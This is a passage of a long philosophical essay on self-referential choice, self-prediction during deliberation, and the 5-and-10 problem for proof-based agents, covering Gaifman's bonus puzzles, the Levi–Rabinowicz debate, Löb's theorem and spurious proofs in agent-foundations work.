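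2. But a man who takes one box because he expects $110 for it is acting perfectly rationally. Mr Z. pays no bonus, and Adam leaves with $10.
3. Adam foresees this. If taking one box is now the rational choice, taking both must be the irrational one, so he thinks of taking both and expects $120.
4. A man who takes both boxes because he expects $120 for them is acting rationally too. Again there is no bonus, and Adam leaves with $20.

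If Adam chooses either option in order to get the bonus, he loses the bonus because that was his reason. As soon as he has chosen, he wishes he had chosen the other option.

Whether Adam is rational depends here on what he believes, not on what the boxes contain. Gaifman gives two definitions:

- A choice is *strongly rational* if, for every alternative, the agent believes that the alternative is not better.
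- A choice is *weakly rational* if there is no alternative that the agent believes to be better.

Weak and strong rationality differ when an agent has no opinion. If you pick one of two sealed envelopes with no idea which holds more, you believe neither that the other is better nor that it isn't, so your choice is weakly but not strongly rational. Gaifman calls a choice *irrational* if it is not weakly rational, and *non-rational* if it is not strongly rational. The puzzle arises whether Mr Z. means irrational or non-rational, because if Adam believes that his choice will win the bonus, he believes that it is the best one available.

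Both definitions assume that the agent's beliefs are consistent. An agent with an inconsistent theory of some alternative can derive that the alternative is better than its choice and also that it isn't, so its choice would be both strongly rational and irrational.

Adam cannot escape the puzzle by ignoring the bonus. Having worked out that he cannot win it by trying, he might take both boxes for $20. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, taking one is irrational, and Mr Z. pays $100 for irrational choices. Adam should therefore take one box, which makes that choice rational, so it earns no bonus and the reasoning starts again. Tossing a coin does not help. If Adam tosses because he thinks it rational to do so when he can't decide, he can work out that this earns no bonus either. The toss is then worth $15 on average, less than the $20 he would get by taking both boxes.

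Gaifman takes his solution from the Liar paradox, which concerns sentences like "What I am saying now is false". If the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Calling it neither true nor false avoids this contradiction, but the same reply fails for "This sentence is not true", which logicians call the Strengthened Liar. If that sentence is neither true nor false, it is not true, which is just what it states, so it is true after all. Gaifman answers that such a sentence has no truth-conditions, because to find out whether it is true, one would first have to find out whether it is true, and so on without end. On his view, the sentence therefore states nothing, and the argument that it is true after all wrongly assumes that it states something.

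He treats Mr Z.'s promise in the same way. For the purposes of Adam's deliberation, Mr Z. has not described any condition that a choice could meet. Adam can believe that one box is worse than two without inferring that taking it would earn him $100. He takes both boxes and gets $20.

### Whether the promise is inert

Gaifman admits that the analogy with the Liar fails at one point. Nobody can evaluate the Liar as true or false, but once Adam has chosen, anyone who knows his reasons can say whether he acted irrationally. If he took one box on a whim, believing it to be the worse option, he gets $110. Only Adam has to treat the promise as empty, and only while he is deliberating. Gaifman compares this to G. E. Moore's puzzle about belief. Anyone except Moore can sensibly assert that there is a finch in the garden but that Moore does not believe there is.

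Some people told Gaifman that there is no paradox, because the game is inconsistent. Adam would do best by winning the $100 bonus, so Mr. Z seems to have said that Adam will maximize his winnings if and only if he acts so as not to maximize them. Gaifman replies that this would follow only if Adam could win the bonus by choosing rationally, and he can't. In his view the promise is consistent but *inert*, meaning that a rational agent cannot use it.

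He is right that the game is consistent, and one can see this without accepting the rest of his theory. Mr Z.'s rule fixes a payoff for each way in which Adam might act:

| | Adam believes his choice is best | Adam believes his choice is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | $10 | $110 |
| Both boxes | $20 | $120 |

The entries in the table are consistent with one another, and a contradiction appears only when Adam adds what he knows about himself. Suppose he is certain that he chooses rationally and has concluded that taking both boxes is better. If he then supposes that he takes only the left one, his theory of that option contains both "I take what I believe to be best" and "I take what I believe to be worse". To get an answer, he has to give up one of these beliefs. The left box is worth $10 if he keeps the belief that he is rational and $110 if he gives it up. Adam never settles on an answer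 because he keeps changing his mind about which belief to keep. Gaifman in effect tells him to use only the left-hand column.

"Inert" is a strong word here, because Adam could use the promise at another time. If he heard about it a day in advance and could pay $5 for a drug that would make him choose badly on impulse, it would be sensible to buy it. Gaifman can accept this, since he lets an agent reason freely about its future choices and excludes the promise only from the reasoning behind the choice it applies to. That exclusion needs an argument, because one can get rid of any paradox by ignoring one of its premises.

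Part of Gaifman's argument is the Rational Man, a puzzle that contains no contradiction. Mr Z. promises Adam $100 if he acts *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes, expects $120 and gets it. Yet the bonus gives him no extra reason to want the second box. If that box is locked and opening it would cost $11, he should leave it alone, because it contains only $10. Gaifman says that if Adam pays the $11, he acts non-rationally and also forfeits the bonus.

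On Gaifman's own definitions, this is less clear than it looks. Suppose Adam is convinced that paying the $11 is rational. He then expects 20 − 11 + 100 = $109 if he pays, and only $10 if he doesn't, because he thinks not paying would be irrational and so would earn no bonus. His belief that paying is best makes it strongly rational, so Mr Z. owes him the bonus. If he had instead been convinced that it was rational to leave the second box alone, he would have expected $110 for doing so and would have been right. Either conviction confirms itself, as with the sentence "This sentence is true", which Gaifman names as the counterpart of this puzzle and which can be called true or false without contradiction. So Gaifman is right that the promise does not determine what Adam should do, but we can be sure that the $11 is wasted only if we have already ignored the promise.

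### Cassandra and the acyclicity principle

In another of Gaifman's stories, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 for a couple of weeks and offers her $500 in interest. She is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who is known for predicting how people behave. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise. Cassandra also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway because she is a good soul, and Eve hears of this prediction.

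Suppose Eve's rule is to take the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions, and otherwise to follow her heart, which means lending the money. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve takes her advice and refuses, Cassandra's prediction about Eve turns out wrong and her record drops to seven out of nine (78%), so Eve should have followed her heart. But if Eve lends the money, Cassandra's record improves to eight out of nine (89%), so Eve should have taken her advice.

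An Eve who calculates expected utilities is no better off. She averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's and gives Cassandra more weight the better her record is. Refusing the loan has a value of 0 for her, and lending can turn out in three ways:

| Outcome of lending | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive keeps his promise | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
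| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clive does not repay | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With a weight of 0.8 for Cassandra, the averaged probabilities are 0.3, 0.28 and 0.42, and lending has an expected value of −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's weight falls to, say, 0.7. Lending then has an expected value of 0.36, so Eve should agree. If she agrees, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and the expected value of lending is negative again.

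Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice to guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of how reliable Cassandra is. Eve should go by the record as it stands and refuse. Cassandra's mistake about her can go into the record afterwards.

This is sensible advice, but Eve could reach it without excluding anything, by evaluating each option on the supposition that she takes it. If she lends, Cassandra was right about her, so Cassandra deserves a weight above 0.8, and lending is worth less than −0.86. If she refuses, she gets 0, so refusing is better. The figure of 0.36 is the value of lending given evidence that Eve has only if she does *not* lend. It therefore does not belong in her theory of lending, though it gives her a reason for regret afterwards.

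Gaifman draws a general principle from these cases. In the theory of truth, a statement of the form "'A' is true if p" explains when a sentence is true, and problems arise when p itself concerns the truth of A. For choices, he uses the form "I make 'A' true, for reasons R", where A describes something the agent can bring about. Under his *acyclicity principle*, the reasons R may refer to A but should not refer, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. When there are several options, the reasons may refer to any of them, but not in any essential way to the choosing among them.

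Gaifman allows one exception, which he calls signaling. You might go to the airport to meet a friend who does not need your help, just so that she knows you chose to come. Your reason then refers to your choice, but only as something she will know about. An agent may also reason about its past and future choices, and about other people's choices.

His direct argument for the principle is about intentions. If Mr Z. offers you $100 to make A true, you have a reason to make it true. If he instead offers you $100 for *choosing* to make A true, you can make A true in a way that convinces him you meant it, but you cannot form an intention merely in order to have it. This seems right, and it explains what is odd about the bonuses. It is less obviously relevant to forecasts, because someone who thinks "I will probably take the job" is not trying to produce an intention in herself.

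Gaifman connects self-referring choices to self-prediction by arguing that any informative estimate of how likely I am to choose A refers to my choosing A, and so cannot be among my reasons. He infers that an agent should not make such estimates while it deliberates. The premise supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent should not *use* them, and he partly concedes this by calling credences about one's choices harmless as long as they do not affect the deliberation. He also discusses a friend who knows your preferences, calculates faster than you do, and tells you which option you will choose. You may take that option without finishing your own calculation. In his view, you are merely using her as a calculator, since you had already decided to take whichever option the calculation favored.

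An agent that followed only the weaker rule could still have inconsistent theories. If it is certain that it will take the $10, its theory of taking the $5 is inconsistent, even if it never uses that certainty as a reason. To keep every theory consistent, it must not be certain which amount it will take.

### Options the agent has ruled out

Before Gaifman, other philosophers had argued for a ban on self-prediction, under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. According to the *weak thesis*, an agent choosing among options does not give any of them a credence of 0 or 1. According to the *strong thesis*, the agent does not give them any credences at all.

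Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both theses against Rabinowicz after amending the weak one. The amended thesis requires the agent to regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything the agent fully believes. A serious possibility can have a probability of 0. If you toss a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads fails to settle at one half is 0, yet you need not rule it out.

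Levi's weak thesis therefore requires the theory of every option to be consistent. This requirement is easy to meet on his view, because he holds that anything an agent is certain it will not do is not an option for it, even if it is able to do it and would prefer to. The agent that knows it will take the $10 meets the requirement because taking the $10 is its only option. Rabinowicz calls this view of options controversial, and it is strange here, since nothing prevents the agent from picking up the $5.

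The ban also requires an agent not to hold beliefs that together imply what it will choose. Otherwise its theories may be inconsistent even if it never thinks about what it will do. One of these beliefs is usually that it is rational. Rabinowicz points out that game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality, which implies that each player knows that he himself is rational. If such a player can work out which of his options are irrational, he knows that he will not take them, contrary to the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks that game theorists can usually use a weaker assumption, that each player believes the *others* to be rational, believes that they believe the same of the others, and so on. That would be enough for reasoning about an opponent, though it is odd for a player to be confident that everyone else is rational but not that he is.

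### Bets on one's own acts

Levi uses a bet to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose that the agent with the two notes can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10. It can now take either note, with or without the ticket. If the ticket costs $0.99, buying it and taking the $10 brings $10.01, more than any other option. If the ticket costs $1, an agent that takes the $10 breaks even on the ticket. So the agent should be willing to pay up to $1. If its credence that it will take the $10 equals the highest price it will pay for the $1 ticket, it is certain that it will take the $10.

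By the weak thesis, the $5 is then no longer an option. In every choice, any option worse than another would likewise stop being an option before the agent could reject it, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to exclude. Levi does not claim that this is contradictory, but he thinks it would make a theory of rational choice pointless. He concludes that the agent should not have credences about which option it will take, or at least none that it uses to calculate expected values.

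Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but he will not be willing to accelerate if he doubts whether he will swerve. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about whether it will take the $10 should not pay $1 for a ticket that returns at most $1. Levi replies that no such doubt can arise, because taking the $10 with the ticket is a single option and the agent controls whether it happens. If we ask what the agent would pay for the ticket on its own, we are no longer talking about an agent deliberating about the notes.

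Levi seems right about what the agent would pay, and Rabinowicz about what this shows. A boxer who can throw a fight will pay almost any price below its payout for a ticket on his opponent, whatever he thought of his own chances before the ticket was for sale. The price reflects his decision to lose, so we cannot infer from it how likely he thought he was to lose.

Wolfgang Spohn, who defended the strong thesis in 1977, made a related argument that an agent's readiness to bet on its own act depends on how much it can gain, not on the odds. Suppose a ticket costs $12 and pays $18 if the agent takes the $5. The agent should buy it and take the $5, because it ends up with $11 instead of $10. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, the agent should not buy it, because buying it and taking the $5 would leave it with only $7. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so the agent's behavior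 does not reveal any ratio that could serve as its credence.

Rabinowicz notes that this argument works only if the agent is certain that it will take the $5 once it has bought the first ticket, and the weak thesis rules out such certainty about oneself. One can repair the argument by assuming only that the agent thinks it will probably take the $5. The offer of a ticket then makes the act more probable, so one cannot use the ticket to measure how probable the act was before. But the same problem arises for bets on what an agent will do next month, and Levi himself allows an agent to predict its future choices.

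Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but he concludes that it can still have credences about them. He describes a way to measure these credences. The agent agrees to trade a $1 ticket on one of its options at a fixed price, without any idea whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it, so it has no motive to make the ticket win or lose. If its credence in the option is 0.3, and it judges the agreement by the worse of the two sides, it will accept only a price of $0.30, since at any other price one side loses on average. Rabinowicz admits that people almost never have so little idea which side they will get.

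### Whether such credences have any use

Spohn also had a simpler argument for the strong thesis. To compare its options, an agent needs to know how probable each result is *given* each option. It then takes the best option, regardless of how likely it was to choose it, so its credences about its own acts play no part in the decision. The model Spohn uses in *Strategic Rationality* leaves these credences out. The agent has a separate set of probabilities for each course of action, rather than a single set that covers both its acts and the rest of the world. Each set gives its own course of action a probability of 1.

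This gives every option a consistent theory. In the set of probabilities for taking the $5, the agent certainly takes the $5 and ends up $5 richer. It never has to divide by a credence of 0, because it assigns no credence at all, not even 0, to taking the $5. But the model does not specify where the separate sets come from. If an agent knew yesterday that it would take the $10, it must leave that knowledge out of its probabilities for taking the $5, and it must also decide what else to leave out.

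Rabinowicz doubts that uselessness would be a good reason for an agent to give up its credences about what it will choose. The agent may have had excellent evidence yesterday about what it would do today. It still has this evidence when it starts to deliberate, so it seems to have no reason to drop a belief based on it. He also thinks that these credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and the agent is unlikely to take it anyway, the agent can save time by not thinking about it much.

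An agent's own inclinations can also be evidence about what its acts would cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses a case that Andy Egan devised. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred, and things would be better if he were dead. Killing him is worth 10 to you, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Among people like you, 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Of the people with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, but they never miss.

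If your credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, shooting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so you seem to have good reason to shoot. But 28% of people like you shoot (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1), and three quarters of those who shoot have the lesion. If you become convinced that you will shoot, your credence in the lesion should rise to 0.75, and shooting then has an expected utility of −5.

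Joyce concludes that you should not act on the figure of 4. It ignores evidence that you already have, namely that you are inclined to shoot, and it is correct only if you are unlikely to do what it recommends. He thinks that an agent should act on its evaluations only if they take account of everything it knows about what its acts would cause, and only if they are compatible with a high level of confidence that it will act rationally. (Which credence about shooting you should settle on is a further question.)

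A supporter of the strong thesis can reply that you should have no credence about the lesion either, as long as you are deliberating. In fact he must say this. Write S for shooting and L for having the lesion. The rules of probability then give

P(S) = (P(L) − P(L | not S)) / (P(L | S) − P(L | not S)) = (0.3 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.28,

so anybody who has the three credences about the lesion also has a credence about shooting. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn and Levi do extend the strong thesis to every event that is probabilistically dependent on the agent's options. Gaifman's principle has a different result. If you judge that your choice has no bearing on whether you have the lesion, you must treat the two as independent. You then keep your credence of 0.3 whatever you are inclined to do, and shoot.

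Neither consequence is attractive. If a doctor has told you that you have a 30% chance of having a lesion, you should not have to forget this when you pick up a gun, or ignore that three quarters of those who shoot have the lesion. This example is a better reason to reject the strong thesis than anything in the dispute about betting.

But it doesn't count against the weak thesis, because your credences about shooting and refraining can both stay above 0. In the model of deliberation that Joyce uses, an agent gradually becomes more confident that it will take the options that look better, and no option drops to a credence of 0 in a single step just because it looks worse. Such an agent could keep a consistent theory of taking the $5 while it deliberated. Joyce requires the agent to be highly confident of its own rationality but doesn't require it to be certain.

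The best-known attack on the strong thesis is Alan Hájek's. In the abstract of his 2015 talk *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, he counts Itzhak Gilboa, Teddy Seidenfeld and Huw Price among the thesis's defenders, along with Levi and Spohn. In the 2016 paper of the same name, he rebuts arguments about agency, decision theory, betting and pointless principles of choice, and suggests many roles that credences about one's options could play. According to a summary by Vavova, he thinks that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. In her reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), she accepts that some of the arguments he attacks are bad, but thinks he overlooks the best argument for the view, its most plausible version, and the reason anyone believed it in the first place.

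In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn still uses decision models without credences about acts, but he is less sure of them than he was, for two reasons. First, someone who adopts a strategy, such as taking the bus if it rains, thereby accepts certain probabilities for his later actions. Second, it is hard to see why a person who can study the causes of other people's actions should be unable to study the causes of his own. Spohn then develops models in which the agent does reflect on these causes, and uses them to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

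*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that *nobody* could always predict an agent that is free to choose, even with full information about the agent and its situation. An agent can make itself hard to predict. Under the diagonal rule, a device from agent foundations, an agent that proves it will not take an option immediately takes it, so no such proof can be correct.

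### Certain and still undecided

The weak thesis matters more for consistency than the strong one, and it too is disputed. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that a person can be certain what she will do and still have to decide whether to do it.

She distinguishes predictions from decisions by the reasons behind them. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because you see some advantage in it. Either way, you come to think that you will lose. But no prediction amounts to a decision. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain, and you are sure they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. If they are going to control your mind and not just your legs, you will still have to decide to go.

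Hieronymi thinks that to make a choice you must believe that what happens depends on your decision, but you need not be uncertain what you will decide. Many philosophers have inferred that you must be uncertain, because you have to regard a choice as open in order to make it. Hieronymi thinks they confuse two meanings of "open", which can mean either that the outcome depends on your decision or that it is uncertain. For someone with a 30% chance of developing an incurable disease, the outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide if she cannot affect it.

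In her best example, you are wondering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is sure that you will, and you trust her judgment of you, so you are sure too. But you have not decided, and you do not yet see the reasons for adopting that she expects you to come to see. As you gradually become persuaded, you do not have to ignore her prediction. If anything, you become more impressed by how well she knows you. This example avoids the objection that you are certain only because you have secretly made up your mind.

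Professor Procrastinate, a stock example in this literature, predicts that he will not write a review that he has strong reason to write. According to *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), people may sometimes use such predictions in deliberation, but the standards that would guide a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some independent force for everyone else. The professor may consider his record when an editor approaches him, but he cannot use it to show that he has no reason to write the review. Levi's view implies that if the professor is certain he won't write the review, writing it is not one of his options.

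If Hieronymi is right, an agent can rationally be certain of its choice while making it, and so can rationally have inconsistent theories of its other options. She does not think the agent has to imagine the alternatives in any robust sense. When I settle whether twice two is four, I reject the answer "no" without picturing a world in which it is correct. Similarly, a parent may decide to tell a child the truth without picturing the lie.

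This is plausible for the parent, but less so for the agent with the two notes. It rejects the $5 because it would end up with less money, and to work that out it needs some theory of what would happen if it took the $5. Suppose that, before it looks at the notes, a trusted friend tells it that it will take the one on the left. It then looks and sees that this is the $10. To decide for itself, it still has to suppose that it takes the $5, even though it is now certain that it won't.

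## How an agent that reasons by proof can be led to take the worse option

One way to keep an agent uncertain of its choice while it compares its options is to have it act before it finds out what it will do. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a program that does this, building on ideas from Nesov and Wei Dai. The program has complete information about itself and its world, uses only material conditionals, and usually chooses well. But a small change in how it searches can make it take the $5.

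### Choosing by proof

Slepnev imagines two computer programs. One of them, world(), calculates a payoff. To do so it runs the other, agent(), which returns a number that stands for an action. Neither program involves any chance, and agent() has access to the code of both. Its task is to make the payoff as large as possible, which it does in three steps:

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
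2. Among the statements proved, pick the one with the largest payoff u.
3. Return the action a from that statement.

The proofs start from the axioms of arithmetic, which are strong enough to prove facts about what programs do. These axioms and the code of the two programs are the agent's background beliefs.

In Newcomb's problem, agent() returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The program world() first runs agent() to fill the opaque box, putting in nothing if the result is 2 and $1 million otherwise. It then runs agent() again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and returns the money in them. One can prove from this code alone that "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The agent finds both proofs and returns 1.

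A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a simpler method: replace agent() with 1 and then with 2 wherever it appears in the code of world(), and see which pays more. This works here, but it fails in a variant described by Nesov, where the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), that always gives the same result as agent(). Replacing only agent() would change the choice but not the prediction, so taking both boxes would look better. An agent that searches for proofs still takes one box, provided it can prove that the two programs agree.

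### Why the consequences appear consistent

Since agent() returns 1, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it does, so the theory of taking both boxes is inconsistent. That theory contains "I get a billion dollars" as well as "I get $1,000". But the agent never finds the statement about a billion dollars, because a direct proof that agent() = 1 has to retrace the agent's whole search, which makes it too long for the search to include. Nesov described this by saying that consequences "appear consistent".

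Readers of Slepnev's post worked out why the agent will not find a shortcut to a contradiction, even if one exists. Suppose that the agent returns 1 but has proved two different payoffs for 2. From these it could prove any payoff for 2, including a billion dollars. If the length limit left room for this extra step, it would have found that proof too and returned 2, contradicting the assumption that it returns 1. It cannot have proved two different payoffs for 1 either. Since it does return 1, world() would then have to return two different numbers, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

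The agent cannot make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that arithmetic is consistent, which the agent cannot prove. If it could, it would conclude that it will find only one payoff for each action and infer that it will take one box. It could then prove anything about taking both.

### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

Here □X means "X is provable from the axioms" and ⊥ means a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means "no contradiction is provable", or that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent set of axioms does not prove ¬□⊥ if it includes enough arithmetic and a machine could list it.

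Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955, while answering a question of Leon Henkin's about sentences that assert their own provability. Suppose that for some statement P you can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, you can then prove P itself. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem implies that a reasoner can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because one would expect a reasoner that trusts its own proofs to accept this for every P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction. "If a contradiction is provable, then it is true" means that the axioms are consistent, so axioms that proved their own consistency would also prove a contradiction.

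The proof below follows Ahrenbach (2024), *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, and uses a sentence ψ constructed to mean "if this sentence is provable, then P".

1. □P → P. (We assume that we have proved this.)
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). (This holds by the construction of ψ.)
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P). (If ψ is provable, then by line 2 so is "□ψ → P". If □ψ is provable as well, then P is provable.)
4. □ψ → □□ψ. (If a statement has a proof, one can prove that it does, by checking the proof.)
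5. □ψ → □P. (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. □ψ → P. (From lines 5 and 1.)
7. ψ. (By line 2, ψ is equivalent to line 6.)
8. □ψ. (We have just proved ψ.)
9. P. (From lines 6 and 8.)

### The spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show how a simple agent comes to take the $5. Let A be the amount the agent takes, 5 or 10, and let U be its payoff, which equals A. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

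Taking the $5 note gives U = 5, and taking the $10 note gives U = 10. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of P, if it searches for long enough.
3. In P, the $5 has the higher payoff, so the agent takes the $5.
4. The world pays 5, so "if A = 5 then U = 5" is true.
5. The agent does not take the $10, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is also true, because its "if" part is false.
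6. Both halves of P are true, so P is true. We have shown that if P is provable, then P is true.
7. This reasoning used only the code of the agent and the world, so the agent's axioms are enough to prove □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

A proof like this is called spurious. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* applies the term to low evaluations of an action that can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling.

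Line 3 depends on a proof of P making P true. Proofs do not usually do this, but here the agent's code guarantees that it acts on such a proof. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a critic objects that this step is peculiar to this kind of case. That is accurate, and an agent with different code might escape, but it is not a gap in the argument. Another participant points out that proving A = 5 is not the same as taking the $5, because a program could be written to take the $10 as soon as it proved A = 5 (an instance of the diagonal rule).

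The agent has not proved anything false, since P is true, and its background beliefs are consistent if arithmetic is. It can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the code of the world. This does not contradict "if A = 10 then U = 0", because the two together imply only that the agent does not take the $10, as Carroll's Outis would argue. But if we add the assumption that it takes the $10, its beliefs become inconsistent.

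So the theory of the *better* option is now the inconsistent one. Demski and Garrabrant compare the program to a person who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief about the $5 is absurd, but it does no harm because she takes the $10 anyway. The program's absurd belief is about the $10, and because it never takes the $10, it never finds out what the $10 is worth. More thinking does not help, since its reasoning contains no mistake to discover.

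### What went wrong

The failure comes from using a material conditional to represent what would happen. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains that the truth of "if A = 10 then U = 0" has nothing to do with what happens to agents that take the $10, so it is irrelevant to the decision. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* makes a similar diagnosis and isn't surprised by the failure. He thinks the bug is quite specific and that a formalism without it should not be particularly hard to invent.

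He identifies the problem correctly but is probably too optimistic about the solution. Slepnev hoped that material conditionals would make a separate theory of counterfactuals unnecessary. Anyone who goes back to counterfactuals still has to decide which beliefs the agent should keep.

Demanding more accurate conditionals doesn't help either. A reader of Slepnev's post imagined a world that pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2. The agent consults an adviser, who is 99% confident that "if you do 1, you get $1" and that "if you do 2, you get $5". The agent does 2, and both conditionals are true. If we scored the adviser by how much probability it gave to false statements, it would do very well. The stricter requirement of proof would rule out this adviser unless it could prove its claim about action 1. But the agent with the two notes has a proof of P and still takes the wrong note.

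### How long the agent searches, and in what order

The agent takes the worse option only if it searches long enough to find the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant's agent would take the $10 by default if it gave up sooner, so it does worse by searching longer. There is no obvious place to set the limit on the search. Slepnev's later post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011; UDT is updateless decision theory) calls the limit a magic constant, because one cannot derive it from the code of the world. But without a limit, an agent that stops at the first conditionals it proves may stop at a "silly" one and make it true by acting on it. According to the post, the bigger problem is that we can't say exactly how silly conditionals differ from serious ones.

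One might object that Demski and Garrabrant's agent is rigged against the $10, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. Suppose it instead looks for any proof about what both notes pay, and takes the note that pays more according to the first such proof it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each note pays its face value.

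This protection is fragile, as Slepnev showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013) discusses the problem for agents that act only once they have proved that an action achieves a goal. In Slepnev's example, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. A second program gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the agent works out what to do by itself.

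The second program searches for a proof of X, the statement "if the agent does 1 it gets 5, and if it does anything else it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent does 1 and gets 5, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and does 1. Slepnev concludes that an adviser restricted to valid arguments can still talk an agent into arbitrary actions.

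Such an adviser can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the other action is better must go through that calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on what happens when the agent does not do 1. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the world paid 0 after the calculation instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

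Benson-Tilsen works out how the order matters for one kind of agent. For each option, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order, asks an oracle (an imaginary device that is always right) whether it is provable that the option has that payoff, and records the first provable payoff. It then takes the option with the highest recorded payoff. If the agent provably does not take some option, every payoff is provable for that option, so the agent records the first one on the list.

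Suppose the list for the $10 note begins with 0 and the list for the $5 note begins with 5. If it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent ends up with $5. This cannot happen if both lists begin with 10, because an agent that provably did not take the $10 would record 10 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it would take the $10.

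The agent must know the order of its own lists to carry out the first argument. Otherwise it cannot infer from the existence of a proof that the $10 pays 0 that it will find that proof before any other about the $10. Benson-Tilsen observes that the agent cannot always make this inference. If it could, it could also prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. His analysis also assumes that arithmetic proves nothing false.

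### Starting with the best outcome

Slepnev's original agent looks at every proof up to its limit and takes the largest payoff, so an inconsistent theory counts in an option's favor. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an algorithm with the same effect. It considers outcomes from best to worst, checks each action in turn for each outcome, and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome being considered.

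Two identical agents run the algorithm in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The algorithm finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the two agents always do the same thing. It then looks for a proof that an action leads to 2, finds one for cooperating, and returns "cooperate".

The algorithm can fail when we use it to find the best action for another agent. Suppose High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the other agent always chooses Low. We can prove that this agent does not choose Med, so by explosion we can also prove that Med leads to 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it wrongly picks Med. Slepnev had warned that his own agent would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about other agents the way it reasons about itself.

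The algorithm does better when it reasons about its own choice. Suppose the algorithm provably does not take a certain action. Then one can also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. Since the algorithm looks for the best outcome first, it would return either that action or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't return the first, since it provably doesn't take it, so it returns the other and really gets the best outcome. If there is no action that it provably does not take, then none of the proofs it finds is spurious. In both cases, it gets the best outcome it can prove to be attainable.

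The algorithm needs an oracle to determine what is provable. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a runnable program. They worry more about cases where no proof connects an action to a definite outcome, for example because chance is involved or other agents are trying to prove what this one will do. If the agent maximizes expected utility instead, it has to condition on actions it assigns probability 0.

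### Adding a little doubt

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent can fail even when it is uncertain what choice it faces. If it is 95% confident that the choice is between the two notes, the spurious proof can still work in the cases that make up that 95%.

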